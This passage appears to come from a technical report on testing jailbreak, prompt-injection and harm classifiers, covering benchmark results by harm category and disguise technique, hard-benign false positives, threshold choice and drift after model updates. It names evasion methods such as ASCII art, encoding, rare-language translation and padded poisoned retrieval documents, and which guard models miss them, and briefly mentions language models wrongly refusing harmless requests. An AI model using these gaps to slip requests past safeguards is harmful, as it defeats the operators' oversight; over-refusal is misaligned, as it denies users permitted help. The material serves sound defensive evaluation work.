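The experiments above suggest how to build the private part of the suite. It should match the public part in its categories, their proportions and the share of benign cases, or the gap between the two scores will be as hard to interpret as Young's. It also needs newly written templates, because a developer who had trained on the public templates would score higher on random cases drawn from them. The private part should also include a few extra categories, since Luz de Araujo and Roth found no improvement on classes that their models hadn't trained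 on.

Even carefully matched parts won't be equally difficult. A tester can estimate the difference with an older classifier finished before the public part came out. Suppose the detection rates in one category are as follows.

| Classifier | Public part | Private part | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished before publication | 80% | 74% | 6 points |
| Finished after publication | 96% | 75% | 21 points |

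The older classifier can't have trained on the public cases, so its 6-point drop suggests that the private cases are harder. The newer one drops 15 points more than the older one, which is reason to suspect that training on the suite raised its public score. On the private cases, it is only one point better than the older one. This comparison of drops assumes that the extra difficulty affects both classifiers equally, so using several older classifiers is safer than using one.

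When a suite's makers replace its private cases, they should run some of the same classifiers on the old and new cases, so that later readers can tell whether a lower score comes from a harder test or a worse classifier. They can then publish the old cases with a date. Dates are useful in any suite. Chen and colleagues recorded when each injection they collected from live websites appeared, so a tester could score a detector only on attacks newer than its training data.

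A private set also becomes less useful as a test with repeated use. If developers see their score, adjust the classifier and try again, they are fitting it to the private cases without ever reading them. To avoid this, Oblakov and colleagues reserved 156 Russian dialogues before development and tested only the finished model on them, once. Sending private cases to a vendor's online service is another risk, because it gives the vendor a copy.

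On the reserved set, the model wrongly flagged 40 of 71 harmless replies (56.3%), compared with 4.3% and 19.3% on two sets that the team had consulted during development. It detected 91.0% of the attacks in users' messages, no worse than before. The harmless replies all come from role-play that began with a jailbreak attempt, so their unusual style may explain the false positives, and repeated use of the other sets may have had little to do with them. Either way, the team's results on the other two sets did not suggest that the false-positive rate could be so high.

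## Do classifiers fail by type of attack?

Category suites are worth the effort only if a classifier's failures cluster in particular categories. If it missed one attack in ten regardless of topic and wording, every category would have a detection rate of about 90%, and a tester would learn nothing new from separate rates. BELLS-O, which Waibl and colleagues published in June 2026 and have since revised, is useful for checking this because it applies the same categories to many guard models. Of its 33 systems, 24 classified harmful requests, 23 classified harmful answers and 19 classified jailbreaks and prompt injections.

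### Results by harm category

The set of direct requests has 100 harmful requests in each of 11 categories, plus 300 benign ones, all meant to be clear cases. The leading systems catch 93% to 95% of the harmful requests and 94% to 96% of the harmful answers in the matching set. The table gives the mean detection rate across systems and the rates of three individual systems on requests. Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, a guard model from Alibaba, had the highest overall rate. GPT-5.2 is a general language model that classified each text only as harmful or not, and analyze-text is Microsoft's moderation service.

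| Harm category | Mean, requests (%) | Qwen3Guard (%) | GPT-5.2 (%) | analyze-text (%) | Mean, answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating, plagiarism and spam | 65.7 | 88 | 82.4 | 21 | 71.5 |
| Hate speech | 73.3 | 85 | 64.4 | 90 | not tested |
| Fraud and manipulation | 74.4 | 93 | 94.8 | 26 | 77.9 |
| Privacy | 76.1 | 93 | 93.2 | 13 | 88.8 |
| Self-harm | 77.6 | 91 | 66.6 | 90 | 86.4 |
| Cyberattacks | 85.9 | 99 | 99.8 | 7 | 89.9 |
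| Sexual content | 86.5 | 100 | 93.0 | 93 | 85.6 |
| Other illegal activities | 86.9 | 98 | 98.2 | 29 | 90.8 |
| Physical harm | 90.1 | 98 | 96.0 | 74 | 95.3 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 90.5 | 100 | 99.0 | 51 | 93.4 |
| Harm to minors | 90.6 | 99 | 97.2 | 88 | 92.5 |

Even the best system, Qwen3Guard, fails more in some categories than in others. It missed 56 of the 1,100 harmful requests, and 36 of those misses were in hate speech, cheating and self-harm. If the misses were spread at random, each category would have about five, and a pattern this uneven would occur less than once in a million times. Qwen3Guard still caught 85% of the requests in its worst category, a rate many operators would accept.

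The differences matter more when an operator is choosing between systems. GPT-5.2 catches 89.5% of all the harmful requests and analyze-text only 52.9%, but analyze-text is far better on hate speech and self-harm, and the operator of a support forum might care about little else. Its high rates are mostly in the traditional subjects of content moderation, and it catches only 7% of requests about cyberattacks. The analyze-text figures come from a single run, while most of the others are averages of five.

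Waibl and colleagues define a blind spot as a category where a system's detection rate is at least 20 points below its own overall rate. They found 30 across the two datasets. With 100 cases per category, each rate could be off by up to about nine points, so some of the smaller gaps may be due to chance.

#### What a low category rate can mean

A classifier can recognise a topic and still have a low detection rate for requests about it. GPT-5.2 caught 66.6% of requests about self-harm but 95.2% of the answers. On the same topic, Claude Haiku 4.5 caught 38.2% of requests and 89.0% of answers. On privacy, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 48.6% of requests and 96.0% of answers. The models may apply a higher threshold to questions than to answers that give instructions, especially when the person asking seems to be in distress.

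The wording of the tester's question also affects accuracy. With a longer prompt that explained the moderation task, Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy on the direct requests rose from 74.5% to 84.5%, while GPT-5.2's fell from 93.9% to 86.1%. Waibl and colleagues used the short prompt for every general model, so the results in the table depend partly on how each model interprets the word "harmful". This probably contributes to the low rates on cheating and spam, because people also disagree about how harmful those are.

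The source of the text is another possible cause. In most categories, the team wrote 30 requests by hand, took 40 from existing datasets and generated 30 with a language model. For ethical reasons, the team wrote none about harm to minors, so 70 of those come from a language model. Of the 24 systems, 23 did worse on the handwritten requests than on the generated ones. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, scored 41.9% on the handwritten requests and 77.4% on the generated ones. Harm to minors may therefore have the highest mean partly because it has no handwritten requests, which are the hardest kind.

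### The same requests in different disguises

Attacks collected from the internet make it hard to separate the effect of topic from the effect of technique. Suppose a detector catches 95% of weapons requests and 75% of fraud requests, whatever the disguise. If 100 role-play attacks include 80 about fraud and 20 about weapons, and 100 encoded attacks include 20 about fraud and 80 about weapons, the detection rates will be 79% for role-play and 91% for encoding. A tester would wrongly conclude that role-play is the better disguise.

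A crossed design prevents this by combining every topic with every technique. BELLS-O applies each group of techniques to the same 720 requests, so every group has the same mix of topics and difficulty. It also disguises the benign requests in the same ways as the harmful ones, which shows whether a system is reacting to the request or to the disguise.

The 13 techniques form nine groups because the five psychological ones, such as role-play and false authority, share a group. Each request got only one of those five because the scenarios were expensive to generate. The table shows median rates for all 19 systems, and separately for the 14 general language models and the five dedicated jailbreak and injection detectors. Each system classified each prompt once.

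| Technique | All 19: attacks flagged (%) | General models: attacks flagged (%) | General models: benign flagged (%) | Dedicated detectors: attacks flagged (%) | Dedicated detectors: benign flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding | 77.7 | 91.4 | 2.1 | 54.7 | 43.0 |
| Translation into a rarely supported language | 73.9 | 80.2 | 0.0 | 16.6 | 8.1 |
| Request inside structured data | 96.0 | 96.2 | 43.5 | 89.4 | 82.0 |
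| ASCII art | 11.6 | 10.1 | 0.5 | 43.1 | 44.0 |
| Sensitive words broken up | 90.0 | 91.0 | 0.5 | 38.4 | 51.0 |
| Meaningless text added at the end | 90.2 | 90.8 | 0.0 | 10.3 | 4.0 |
| Psychological techniques | 85.3 | 85.9 | 16.8 | 70.5 | 70.0 |
| Request after harmless questions and answers | 88.2 | 91.7 | 0.5 | 5.6 | 1.0 |
| Request among harmless questions and answers | 83.5 | 89.4 | 1.0 | 6.5 | 5.0 |

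ASCII art, in which keyboard characters form the shapes of large letters, is by far the weakest category, with a median detection rate of 11.6%. Seventeen of the 19 systems caught less than half of these attacks. PIGuard caught 90% and LLM Guard caught 100%, but they also flagged 88% and 100% of the benign requests drawn in the same way. These two systems were detecting the use of ASCII art, and no system reliably detected the content of the drawn text.

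These are only detection rates, and Waibl and colleagues didn't test whether a chatbot could read the drawings and answer them. If the chatbot reads them as badly as the guard model does, a miss may do no harm. The danger is greatest when a small guard model protects a chatbot that reads the drawings much better than the guard model does.

General models and dedicated detectors fail on different techniques. Most dedicated detectors miss nearly all the requests placed before or after harmless questions, where the wording is ordinary and only the content is harmful. With ASCII art, broken-up words and psychological techniques, they flag benign requests about as often as harmful ones, so they seem to be responding to the disguise. BELLS-O counts these flags on benign requests as mistakes, because it labels requests by their content, however they are disguised. An operator who wants to block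 every jailbreak attempt, harmful or not, might disagree.

Complexity alone doesn't explain these misses. Waibl and colleagues also used the BET tool to apply 843 combinations of small changes to ten harmful requests and one benign one. The general models' median detection rate was 85.3% with one change, 88.6% with two and 88.5% with three or more. Their median false-positive rate rose from 2.8% with one change to 23.2% with three or more, but this is based on rewrites of a single benign request.

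A crossed design can also reveal combinations of topic and technique that are harder to detect than either alone. Ten topics (hate speech is excluded) and nine groups of techniques make 90 combinations, with about 61 attacks in each. A guard model might catch fraud in plain English and weapons in Bengali but miss fraud in Bengali. Separate rates for topics and techniques would not reveal this, because the first average over techniques and the second over topics.

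### What changed since the 2025 benchmark

BELLS-O is the third in a series. The first BELLS paper, from 2024, introduced software for running any guard system on any dataset, but had no curated set of attacks. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* added one in July 2025, with 990 direct prompts, more than 5,000 jailbreaks and 11 harm categories. It mainly concluded that detecting misuse requires the general abilities of a large language model. When simply asked whether a prompt was harmful, GPT-4 and five other general models all scored higher overall than the five specialised products.

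BELLS-O no longer supports that conclusion for direct requests. Specialised guard models are in the leading group for both requests and answers, and they do not differ significantly from the best general models. This is partly because the products are better and partly because the testing changed. Two of the five products tested in 2025, LLM Guard and Prompt Guard, are jailbreak and injection detectors, and they caught almost no plain harmful requests. LLM Guard scored 0% in nine of the 11 categories. Waibl and colleagues test each specialised system only on the task it was built for, so these detectors no longer lower the results for specialised systems on direct requests.

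The newer result depends largely on which specialised systems the testers included. Llama Guard 4 is in both benchmarks, so it gives a rough idea of how much changed apart from that choice. It averaged about 63% across the harm categories in 2025 and caught 70.4% of the direct requests in BELLS-O. The prompts are different, so the rise doesn't measure progress, but the model was well behind the leaders both times.

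The 2025 categories also contain an exception to that paper's own conclusion. On a category called "expert advice", the six general models caught between 3.3% and 30.0% of the requests, while Lakera's product caught 43.3% and Llama Guard 4 caught 46.7%. There were only about 30 requests per category, so these figures are imprecise. BELLS-O has no such category, which removes one of the general models' worst weaknesses from the comparison. (Readers who look up the 2025 results should know that the two detection columns in its main table appear to be swapped. Lakera's average over the direct-request categories is 66.5%, for example, which is the figure printed as its rate on jailbreaks.)

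The conclusion holds up better for jailbreaks, where general models still offer the best combination of high detection and few false alarms. But a newer or larger model is not reliably better at catching attacks. Waibl and colleagues compared six pairs of related models. In five, the newer or larger one flagged fewer benign prompts, and in three of those five it also caught fewer attacks. For example, GPT-5.4 caught 86.4% of jailbreaks on average, while GPT-5.2 caught 90.5%.

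### When every category scores well

Results from PIDS-Bench seem to contradict the case for category suites. Shire and Kim sorted prompt injections into six subtypes, including role-play, encoded attacks and data extraction. They trained two small language models, DistilBERT and DeBERTa, as detectors, and both caught 96% to 100% of the attacks in every subtype. Shire and Kim conclude that attack type is not a main source of failure for these detectors. The serious errors were on benign text about security and on texts from unfamiliar domains.

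The results by domain show that missed attacks can still cluster. DistilBERT caught more than 99% of injections written in medical, legal or financial language, but only 43.5% of those written in the language of programming. A tester could have listed subject domains as categories from the start. The six subtypes were uninformative because the differences between them had little effect on these detectors.

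One likely explanation is that training corrects errors wherever there are plenty of examples, until detection rates are high in every category the training data covers well. Among those categories, the type of attack then no longer predicts how well the detector does, and new cases from the same sources are easy too. If this is right, categories in a detector's training data should have similar rates, and large gaps should appear mainly between categories that were missing from it.

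PIDS-Bench fits this explanation well. The training data included all six subtypes, and almost every attack in the subtype test came from the same sources as the training data. The training data also included the three kinds of altered spelling in another test, where both detectors caught nearly 99% of attacks. The programming texts came from a new source, as did the medical, legal and financial texts, but only the programming texts caused trouble, so an unfamiliar category may or may not be a weak one. A simple word-counting model trained on the same data caught 91.6% of the programming injections.

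A better test would use detectors that weren't trained on the benchmark's data. Prompt Guard 2, for example, caught only 36.9% of the injections in the main test, so its detection rate could vary widely between subtypes.

The evidence from BELLS-O is mixed, partly because outsiders don't know what most of the systems were trained on. Gaps in training data could explain the results for the larger version of Prompt Guard 2. It caught 93.1% of a public collection of jailbreaks written by real users, which probably resemble its training data, but none of the 620 encoded attacks and none of the 620 in ASCII art. Such gaps don't explain GPT-5.2's results on self-harm, because the model recognised 95.2% of harmful answers on that subject and so must be familiar with it.

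The hate speech results are also hard to explain this way. Hate speech is one of the oldest subjects in content moderation, and guard models have presumably been trained on a great deal of it. Yet five specialised systems each detected exactly 83% of the hate speech in BELLS-O. If they all missed the same 17 texts, the cause could be those texts or their gold labels. Comparing the systems' verdicts on each text would show whether they did.

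Some failures therefore come from unfamiliar categories, and others from disagreement about what counts as harmful. Only an experiment that controls the training data can separate the two causes. The nearest example is Luz de Araujo and Roth's experiment with HateCheck, where training on some classes of tests didn't help with the classes left out. The category list used to collect training data is thus a poor choice for a developer's final test, because categories missing from that data are more likely to reveal a weakness.

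### Attacks that belong to two categories

Category rates also depend on how the tester handles attacks that fit more than one category. One prompt can tell a model to ignore its rules, give it a character to play and ask for private data. Shire and Kim rank the subtypes and assign a prompt that matches several to the highest-ranked one. Direct orders to ignore earlier instructions come first, role-play second and encoded attacks fifth. Two people who independently labelled 150 of the prompts agreed on 80.7% of them, with a Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, of 0.758.

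A different order can change the rates even if the detector stays the same. Suppose a test has 60 direct orders, of which a detector catches 57; 20 encoded attacks, of which it catches 10; and another 20 attacks that are both, of which it catches 6.

| Rule for attacks that are both | Rate for direct orders | Rate for encoded attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as direct orders | 63 of 80 (78.8%) | 10 of 20 (50.0%) |
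| Count them as encoded attacks | 57 of 60 (95.0%) | 16 of 40 (40.0%) |
| Count them in both categories | 63 of 80 (78.8%) | 16 of 40 (40.0%) |

The overall rate is 73% each time. The detector's real problem is encoding, but the first rule makes it look like trouble with direct orders. Counting an attack in every category it fits is usually better, because then no category's result depends on the order of the list. The category totals add up to more than the number of attacks, so the tester has to calculate the overall rate separately.

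BELLS-O doesn't have this problem with techniques, because its makers disguised the prompts themselves and know which technique each one uses. It does need a rule for sorting prompts into topics. For example, "Illegal activities" covers only crimes that don't belong in an earlier category, so its detection rate would change if fraud were counted there instead of under manipulation.

Two suites can also use the same name for different things. GPT-5.2 caught 96.0% of the prompt injections in one public dataset and 36.5% of those in another. Waibl and colleagues point out that many injections in the second dataset don't ask for anything very harmful, and the general models were asked only to judge harm. A single rate for "prompt injection" would average two different tasks.

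### Finding weak groups without a list

A category's detection rate can hide a group of attacks that the classifier usually misses. In BELLS-O, GPT-5-mini caught 29.0% of the encoded attacks and Ministral 14B caught 30.2%. These rates are averages over several encodings, so each model may recognise some encodings almost every time and miss the rest. A separate rate for each encoding would show whether this is the case. A high rate can also hide a weak group. DeBERTa's lowest subtype rate in PIDS-Bench was 95.8%, or about eight misses in 200 attacks, and all eight could be of one kind.

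A slice is any set of texts with something in common, and slice discovery methods look for slices where the classifier is wrong unusually often. One approach searches recorded attributes, such as length, language and source, and then combinations of them. It could find Claude Haiku 4.5's weakness on handwritten requests, for example, but it can't find a pattern in an attribute that nobody recorded.

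Another approach groups the texts themselves:

1. Run the classifier on texts with gold labels and mark its errors.
2. Use a language model to turn each text into a list of numbers, so that similar texts get similar lists.
3. Group texts whose lists are close together, sometimes taking the errors into account so that texts the classifier got wrong are more likely to end up in the same group.
4. Rank the groups by error rate, ignoring those with only a few texts.
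5. Have a person read the worst groups and decide what their texts have in common.
6. Collect or write new cases of that kind, and test the classifier on them.

The last step is essential because searching many groups will turn up bad ones by chance. Suppose a detector misses 5% of attacks of every kind, and a tester divides 2,000 attacks into 100 groups of 20. There is about an 80% chance that at least one group will have a miss rate of 20% or more. A person who reads that group may well find something its texts share and mistake it for the cause. If the miss rate is just as high on new cases, chance is a much less likely explanation.

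The result also depends on how the language model represents the texts. If the representation mainly reflects subject matter, the groups will resemble topics, and an attack technique that works on every topic will be spread across them, with only a few examples in each. A tester can try several representations, but each one adds groups to search and chances of a false discovery.

Slice discovery can only find weaknesses that already have examples in the data. If every text is an ordinary English sentence, no method of grouping will show that the classifier can't read ASCII art. Someone has to think of that category and write the cases. Slice discovery is most useful afterwards, for checking whether the misses within a category share a feature that should make them a separate category.

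## How thresholds and false positives change the meaning of a detection rate

Detection rates by category mean very little without false-positive rates measured at the same threshold. A program that flags every text has a detection rate of 100% in every attack category, and one that flags half of all texts at random has a rate of about 50% in every category. Neither program can distinguish attacks from harmless texts, but only the false-positive rate shows this, because it is as high as the detection rate.

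The false-positive rate depends in turn on which benign texts the tester picked, so a report could give very different rates for the same detector at the same threshold. At one threshold, the DeBERTa detector that Shire and Kim trained flags 1.2% of the ordinary requests in its held-out test, 31% of harmless requests about security and similar topics from public collections, and 81% of harmless requests that a script has reformatted or padded with other text.

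### Benign texts that resemble attacks

Suites for injection detectors therefore include hard-benign cases, which are harmless texts that share words or form with an attack. Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, built a set of them called NotInject around words that are typical of injections, such as "ignore". To find these words, they ranked every word by how common it is in a collection of ordinary requests and again in a collection of injections. For a word $w$, the difference between the two ranks is

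$$\Delta r(w) = R_{\text{benign}}(w) - R_{\text{attack}}(w)$$

A word that ranks 2,000th in ordinary requests and 50th in injections has a difference of 1,950, which makes it a strong candidate. GPT-4o-mini removed irrelevant candidates, and three people with security expertise scored the rest, which left 113 trigger words. GPT-4o-mini then wrote 339 harmless sentences, 113 with one trigger word, 113 with two and 113 with three. The model and then human reviewers checked that none contained an injection.

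The four openly available detectors that Li and Liu tested each got less than 60% of these sentences right. Li and Liu compare this with the 50% expected from random guessing, but NotInject contains no attacks, so a program that never flags anything would score 100%. The result is clearer as a false-positive rate, which was above 40% for all four detectors. Lakera Guard and Llama Guard 3 did much better on NotInject, but Li and Liu judged that they detected real attacks too poorly.

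XSTest, a 2024 suite by Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, tests for a related fault in language models, which sometimes refuse a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. Shire and Kim point out that the same mistake can be more serious in a detector. A user can often rephrase a request after a refusal, but a detector blocks the text before it reaches the language model.

#### What PIDS-Bench adds

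A language model wrote NotInject's sentences from a word list, so they may not resemble what people write. PIDS-Bench, by Shire and Kim, has 1,472 hard-benign cases. The researchers took 872 of them from three public collections of conversations and instructions. They chose these texts by topic, without looking at any detector's verdict, and the topics included security, system prompts and the behaviour of language models. They wrote the other 600 for the benchmark, 75 in each of eight groups, including security education, analysis of attacks, technical documentation and harmless role-play.

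The five stress sets are the hard-benign cases, the spelling, subtype and domain tests from the previous section, and a set of reformatted texts. Shire and Kim ran seven detectors. They trained three themselves, one of which only counts words and word pairs, and used the other four as published. All the results below use the usual threshold of 0.5 or the detector's default verdict.

| Detector | F1 on the held-out test | Public hard-benign cases flagged (%) | Written hard-benign cases flagged (%) |
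|---|---|---|---|
| Word counter (trained by Shire and Kim) | 0.966 | 46.2 | 33.2 |
| DistilBERT (trained by Shire and Kim) | 0.983 | 46.1 | 48.4 |
| DeBERTa (trained by Shire and Kim) | 0.988 | 31.4 | 48.1 |
| ProtectAI | 0.904 | 8.3 | 41.0 |
| DeBERTa-PI | 0.804 | 82.5 | 77.3 |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 0.539 | 10.2 | 22.3 |
| Llama Guard 3-1B | 0.569 | 23.7 | 9.7 |

The detector with the best F1 flags almost a third of the public cases. Wrong labels can't explain much of this. One annotator checked 200 of the hard-benign cases and confirmed 197 as benign. A second annotator, who couldn't see the first one's labels, agreed on all but one.

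A detection rate alone would also mislead a buyer choosing between the two published injection detectors. DeBERTa-PI catches 94.4% of the attacks in the held-out test and ProtectAI catches 85.8%, but DeBERTa-PI wrongly flags ten times as many of the public hard-benign cases.

False-positive rates on the written cases don't reliably predict those on the public ones. ProtectAI's rate is about five times higher on the written cases, while the word counter's is lower. The public figure is also an average over different sources. DeBERTa flagged 37.0% of the cases from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of chatbot conversations, but only 18.3% of those from OpenAssistant and 4.7% of those from Dolly. LMSYS supplied 664 of the 872 cases, so the average is 31%; it would be 20% if each collection had the same weight.

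Some of these errors come from vocabulary. In the word counter, "disregard", "system", "guidelines" and "hidden" all push a text towards the attack class. One request asked for an explanation of why it is risky to tell a legal research tool to disregard its system prompt, and it scored 0.717. A list of hand-written patterns did even worse, matching 3.5% of the attacks in the held-out test and 22.9% of the hard-benign cases.

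The detection rate also varies with the form of the text. DeBERTa flagged 59.1% of public cases that contain an explicit instruction such as "act as", and 24.7% of the rest. Shire and Kim found that the source of a text still made a difference after they accounted for its form, but a smaller one.

#### Could a better threshold fix it?

Shire and Kim trained DeBERTa five times, changing only the random seed. For each run, they tried every threshold from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.002 and kept the one with the highest F1 on validation data, a labelled set held back for such choices. The chosen thresholds were 0.01, 0.108, 0.152, 0.444 and 0.904.

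The five detectors nevertheless performed similarly. F1 on the test data hardly varied, and the false-positive rate on the public cases averaged 32.8%, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points. Very different thresholds can give similar results because the detector gives few texts an intermediate score. In the run that Shire and Kim examined, 62.8% of the hard-benign cases scored 0.1 or less and 32.1% scored 0.9 or more. Moving the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 would change the verdict on only about 75 of the 1,472 cases. Readers can therefore infer little about how strict a detector is from its threshold alone.

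This also means that a higher threshold can't clear most of the wrongly flagged harmless texts. Shire and Kim found no threshold, in any run of their three detectors, that gave an F1 of at least 0.95 on the held-out test and flagged at most 10% of the public hard-benign cases. With F1 kept at 0.95 or more, the lowest false-positive rate averaged 22.6% for DeBERTa and 27.7% for DistilBERT, and it was 24.1% for the word counter. The lowest rate in any single run was 12.3%, for DistilBERT.

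This result depends on how many missed attacks the operator will accept. If Shire and Kim dropped the F1 requirement and chose the threshold using the hard-benign labels, DistilBERT could flag as few as 5% of all hard-benign cases, but it would catch only 78.9% of the attacks. The search also covered only the detectors they trained. ProtectAI meets the 10% limit on the public cases at its default threshold, though its F1 is 0.904.

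#### Extra training on hard-benign text

Detectors can be trained on examples of the texts that cause false alarms. Shire and Kim added 419 such "hard-benign" texts to the training data, similar in style to the cases they had written but not copied from them, and retrained both neural detectors five times.

| Hard-benign cases flagged (%) | DeBERTa before | DeBERTa after | DistilBERT before | DistilBERT after |
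|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written for the benchmark | 48.1 | 0.1 | 48.4 | 1.2 |
| From public collections | 31.4 | 31.0 | 46.1 | 39.0 |

The training almost completely fixed the written cases but did not change DeBERTa's results on the public ones. With only five runs, DistilBERT's drop on the public cases could be due to chance. F1 on the held-out test stayed the same, so testing with only F1 and the written cases would have missed that the detector still blocked almost a third of the public cases.

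Adding more of the same kind of text probably wouldn't have helped, since the rate on the public cases showed no trend as the number of added texts rose from 100 to 419. Shire and Kim didn't try adding texts from public collections, which might work better. For now, a developer who trains on one kind of hard-benign text needs to measure false positives on another kind.

### Three ways to choose the operating point

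An operating point is the pair of detection rate and false-positive rate that a threshold produces. A tester comparing several detectors has to set a threshold for each, usually in one of three ways.

The simplest way to set thresholds is to leave each detector at its maker's default. This measures what a customer gets without changing the settings, which is useful for somebody about to install the product. It is less useful for judging which detector better separates attacks from benign text, because one maker may have chosen a more cautious threshold than another.

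A second choice is to tune each threshold on validation data, as Shire and Kim did. Tuning for F1 picks a threshold that suits the mix of attacks and benign texts in that data. Suppose a detector catches 90% of attacks and flags 1% of benign texts at a high threshold, and catches 98% and flags 5% at a lower one. The share of attacks in the validation data then determines which threshold has the higher F1.

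| Share of attacks in the validation data | F1 at the high threshold | F1 at the low threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 94.2% | 96.6% |
| 1 in 100 | 62.3% | 28.3% |

A low threshold chosen on a validation set that is half attacks would flag too many harmless inputs for an operator whose traffic is mostly harmless. PIDS-Bench's validation data is 51% attacks. When Shire and Kim tuned ProtectAI's threshold on it, the best value was 0.002, which raised the detection rate from 85.8% to 91.3% but also raised the false-positive rate on all the hard-benign cases from 21.6% to 32.2%.

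The remaining option is to give every detector the same false-positive rate. The tester runs each detector on the same set of benign texts, finds the score that only 1% of them exceed, and uses that score as the threshold. Differences in detection rate then can't come from one detector having a looser threshold, at least as measured on that set. Liu's comparison of PIGuard's results on BIPIA and AgentDojo used this method, as did Jacob and colleagues' test of PromptShield.

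The weakness of this method is that the common rate holds only for the benign texts used to set it. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) set thresholds for three detectors on 399 ordinary benign prompts and kept those thresholds fixed while testing other material. One test used NotInject. Another used emails and tables from BIPIA, with and without an added injection. Some injections inserted scams or misinformation. Others, which the table calls hijacks, made the language model do something its user hadn't asked for, such as translate or encode its answer. The table gives the percentage of texts flagged.

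| Detector | Benign prompts used to set the threshold | NotInject | Benign documents | Documents with scams or misinformation | Documents with hijacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 1.0 | 46.0 | 39.7 | 35.0 | 30.7 |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 1.0 | 19.2 | 14.5 | 78.3 | 30.7 |
| Prompt Guard 2 (22M) | 1.0 | 13.0 | 2.7 | 10.0 | 3.3 |

The three detectors flag 46%, 19% and 13% of NotInject, even though all three supposedly have a false positive rate of 1%. ProtectAI flags 35.0% of documents containing an injection and 39.7% of clean ones, so flagging 39.7% of all these documents at random would catch more injections without raising the false positive rate. The smaller Prompt Guard flags 3.3% of hijacks and 2.7% of clean documents, so its output barely helps to tell them apart.

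A threshold set this way can also depend on very few texts. One percent of 399 prompts is about four, so the four or so highest-scoring prompts determined each threshold, and replacing a few of them could have moved it noticeably.

Using a common false positive rate is the fairest of the three methods for a buyer if the benign texts resemble the buyer's own traffic. Results at the default threshold are still worth reporting because many customers will never change it. In either case, the tester should keep the threshold fixed across all categories. Setting a separate threshold for each category would make the detection rates look better, but a deployed detector couldn't do this because the category of an incoming attack isn't known in advance.

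### Why ROC-AUC can't replace a threshold

ROC-AUC doesn't need a threshold because it depends only on the order of the scores, so it can stay the same while the detection rate at a fixed threshold falls. If every score falls by 0.3, the order and the ROC-AUC don't change. But with a threshold of 0.5, every attack that used to score between 0.5 and 0.8 now gets through.

Something similar happened when Biswas tested a general language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, as a detector. Its ROC-AUC on the hijacks was 0.909, much higher than the three dedicated detectors', but it missed 80.5% of the hijacks at the threshold set on ordinary prompts. It also flagged only 0.1% of the benign documents, a tenth of the intended rate, so the threshold was too high for documents. A lower one would have caught more of the hijacks.

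Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, found a more extreme case among filters that screen the documents a system retrieves before answering a question. The attacks are documents planted to produce a false answer. In the medical test set, planted documents differed in length from genuine ones, so a filter could use length to help detect them. Kumar and Sahaym padded the planted documents to normal length with shuffled words and ran a filter they had trained themselves.

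| Measure for the same filter on the padded documents | Result |
|---|---|
| ROC-AUC | 0.953 |
| Attacks missed at a threshold that flags 5% of genuine documents | 32.1% |
| Attacks missed at the threshold the filter actually used | 98.6% |

Before the padding, the filter caught every planted document. Afterwards, 94% of them reached the language model, even though the ROC-AUC of 0.953 suggests a good filter. Resetting the threshold would catch about two-thirds of the attacks, but it would also flag one genuine document in 20. The rest would still get through because the filter's ranking of documents had also become worse.

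Researchers often leave out the false-positive rate, which would reveal such a failure. Kumar and Sahaym surveyed 21 published evaluations of defences against planted documents and found that 12 gave no false-positive rate at the threshold in use. ROC-AUC is still useful for finding out why a detector fails. When the detection rate is low, a new threshold may help if ROC-AUC is high, but if ROC-AUC is also low, changing the threshold won't make the detector much better at telling attacks from benign texts.

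### How an operating point drifts

A threshold can also become wrong after a software update, even if the incoming texts stay the same. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, studied this with probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations instead of the text. The operator sets a probe's threshold so that it flags 1% of benign prompts. When the developer releases a new version of the model, the activations change, but the old probe and threshold stay in place.

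The researchers compared false-positive rates before and after 16 updates of public models. They tested two of the updates on a second dataset as well, for a total of 18 comparisons. The rate at least doubled in ten comparisons and fell by at least half in one. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, so an operator who expected 10 false alarms per 1,000 benign prompts would get about 151. The ROC-AUC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any of these 11 comparisons.

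An operator who checks only the ROC-AUC after an update will therefore miss nearly all such failures. In a wider set of comparisons, a check built on ROC-AUC caught 1.9% of the cases in which the false-positive rate had doubled or halved. A check that estimated the new false-positive rate from the scores of stored benign prompts caught 91.8% of those cases and cleared 89.8% of the others.

To restore the false-positive rate, the operator runs the benign prompts that set the original threshold through the new model and sets the new threshold at the score that 1% of them exceed. In the nine comparisons of the study's first phase, this brought the average false-positive rate back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target, without any new labels.

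The stored prompts then need protection from tampering. With 1,000 prompts and a target of 1%, the ten highest scores determine the threshold. If an attacker replaces ten of the prompts with harmful ones that score very high, the new threshold falls among their scores, above almost all others. In the experiment, the probe then flagged at most 1.7% of harmful prompts.

A classifier that reads the text itself won't change when the chatbot behind it does, so these figures don't apply to it directly. But it may drift in the same way when its own maker updates it, and a general language model used as a classifier may change with every release. After an update, an earlier detection rate is out of date until somebody rechecks the false-positive rate.

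### Is it an error to flag a harmless request in a jailbreak wrapper?

A false-positive rate is much harder to interpret when people disagree about what is benign. Lakera Guard, a commercial detector, has the highest detection rate for jailbreaks in BELLS-O, at 95.3%, but its false-positive rate is 81.9%. Many of the texts used to measure the false-positive rate are harmless requests inside a jailbreak prompt, such as an ordinary question in an elaborate role-play, and Waibl and colleagues label them benign.

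The result depends heavily on the label. Suppose a test contains 100 wrapped harmful requests and 100 wrapped harmless ones, and a detector flags each group at Lakera Guard's rate for that group.

| Rule for the gold label | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Judge the request | 95.3% | 81.9% |
| Judge the wrapper | 88.6% | Unknown, as the test has no benign texts |

Under the second rule, the tester would need a set of unwrapped benign requests to check whether the detector raises too many false alarms. On two public prompt-injection datasets, Lakera Guard caught 95.6% of the attacks and flagged 14.4% of the benign texts, so it doesn't flag everything.

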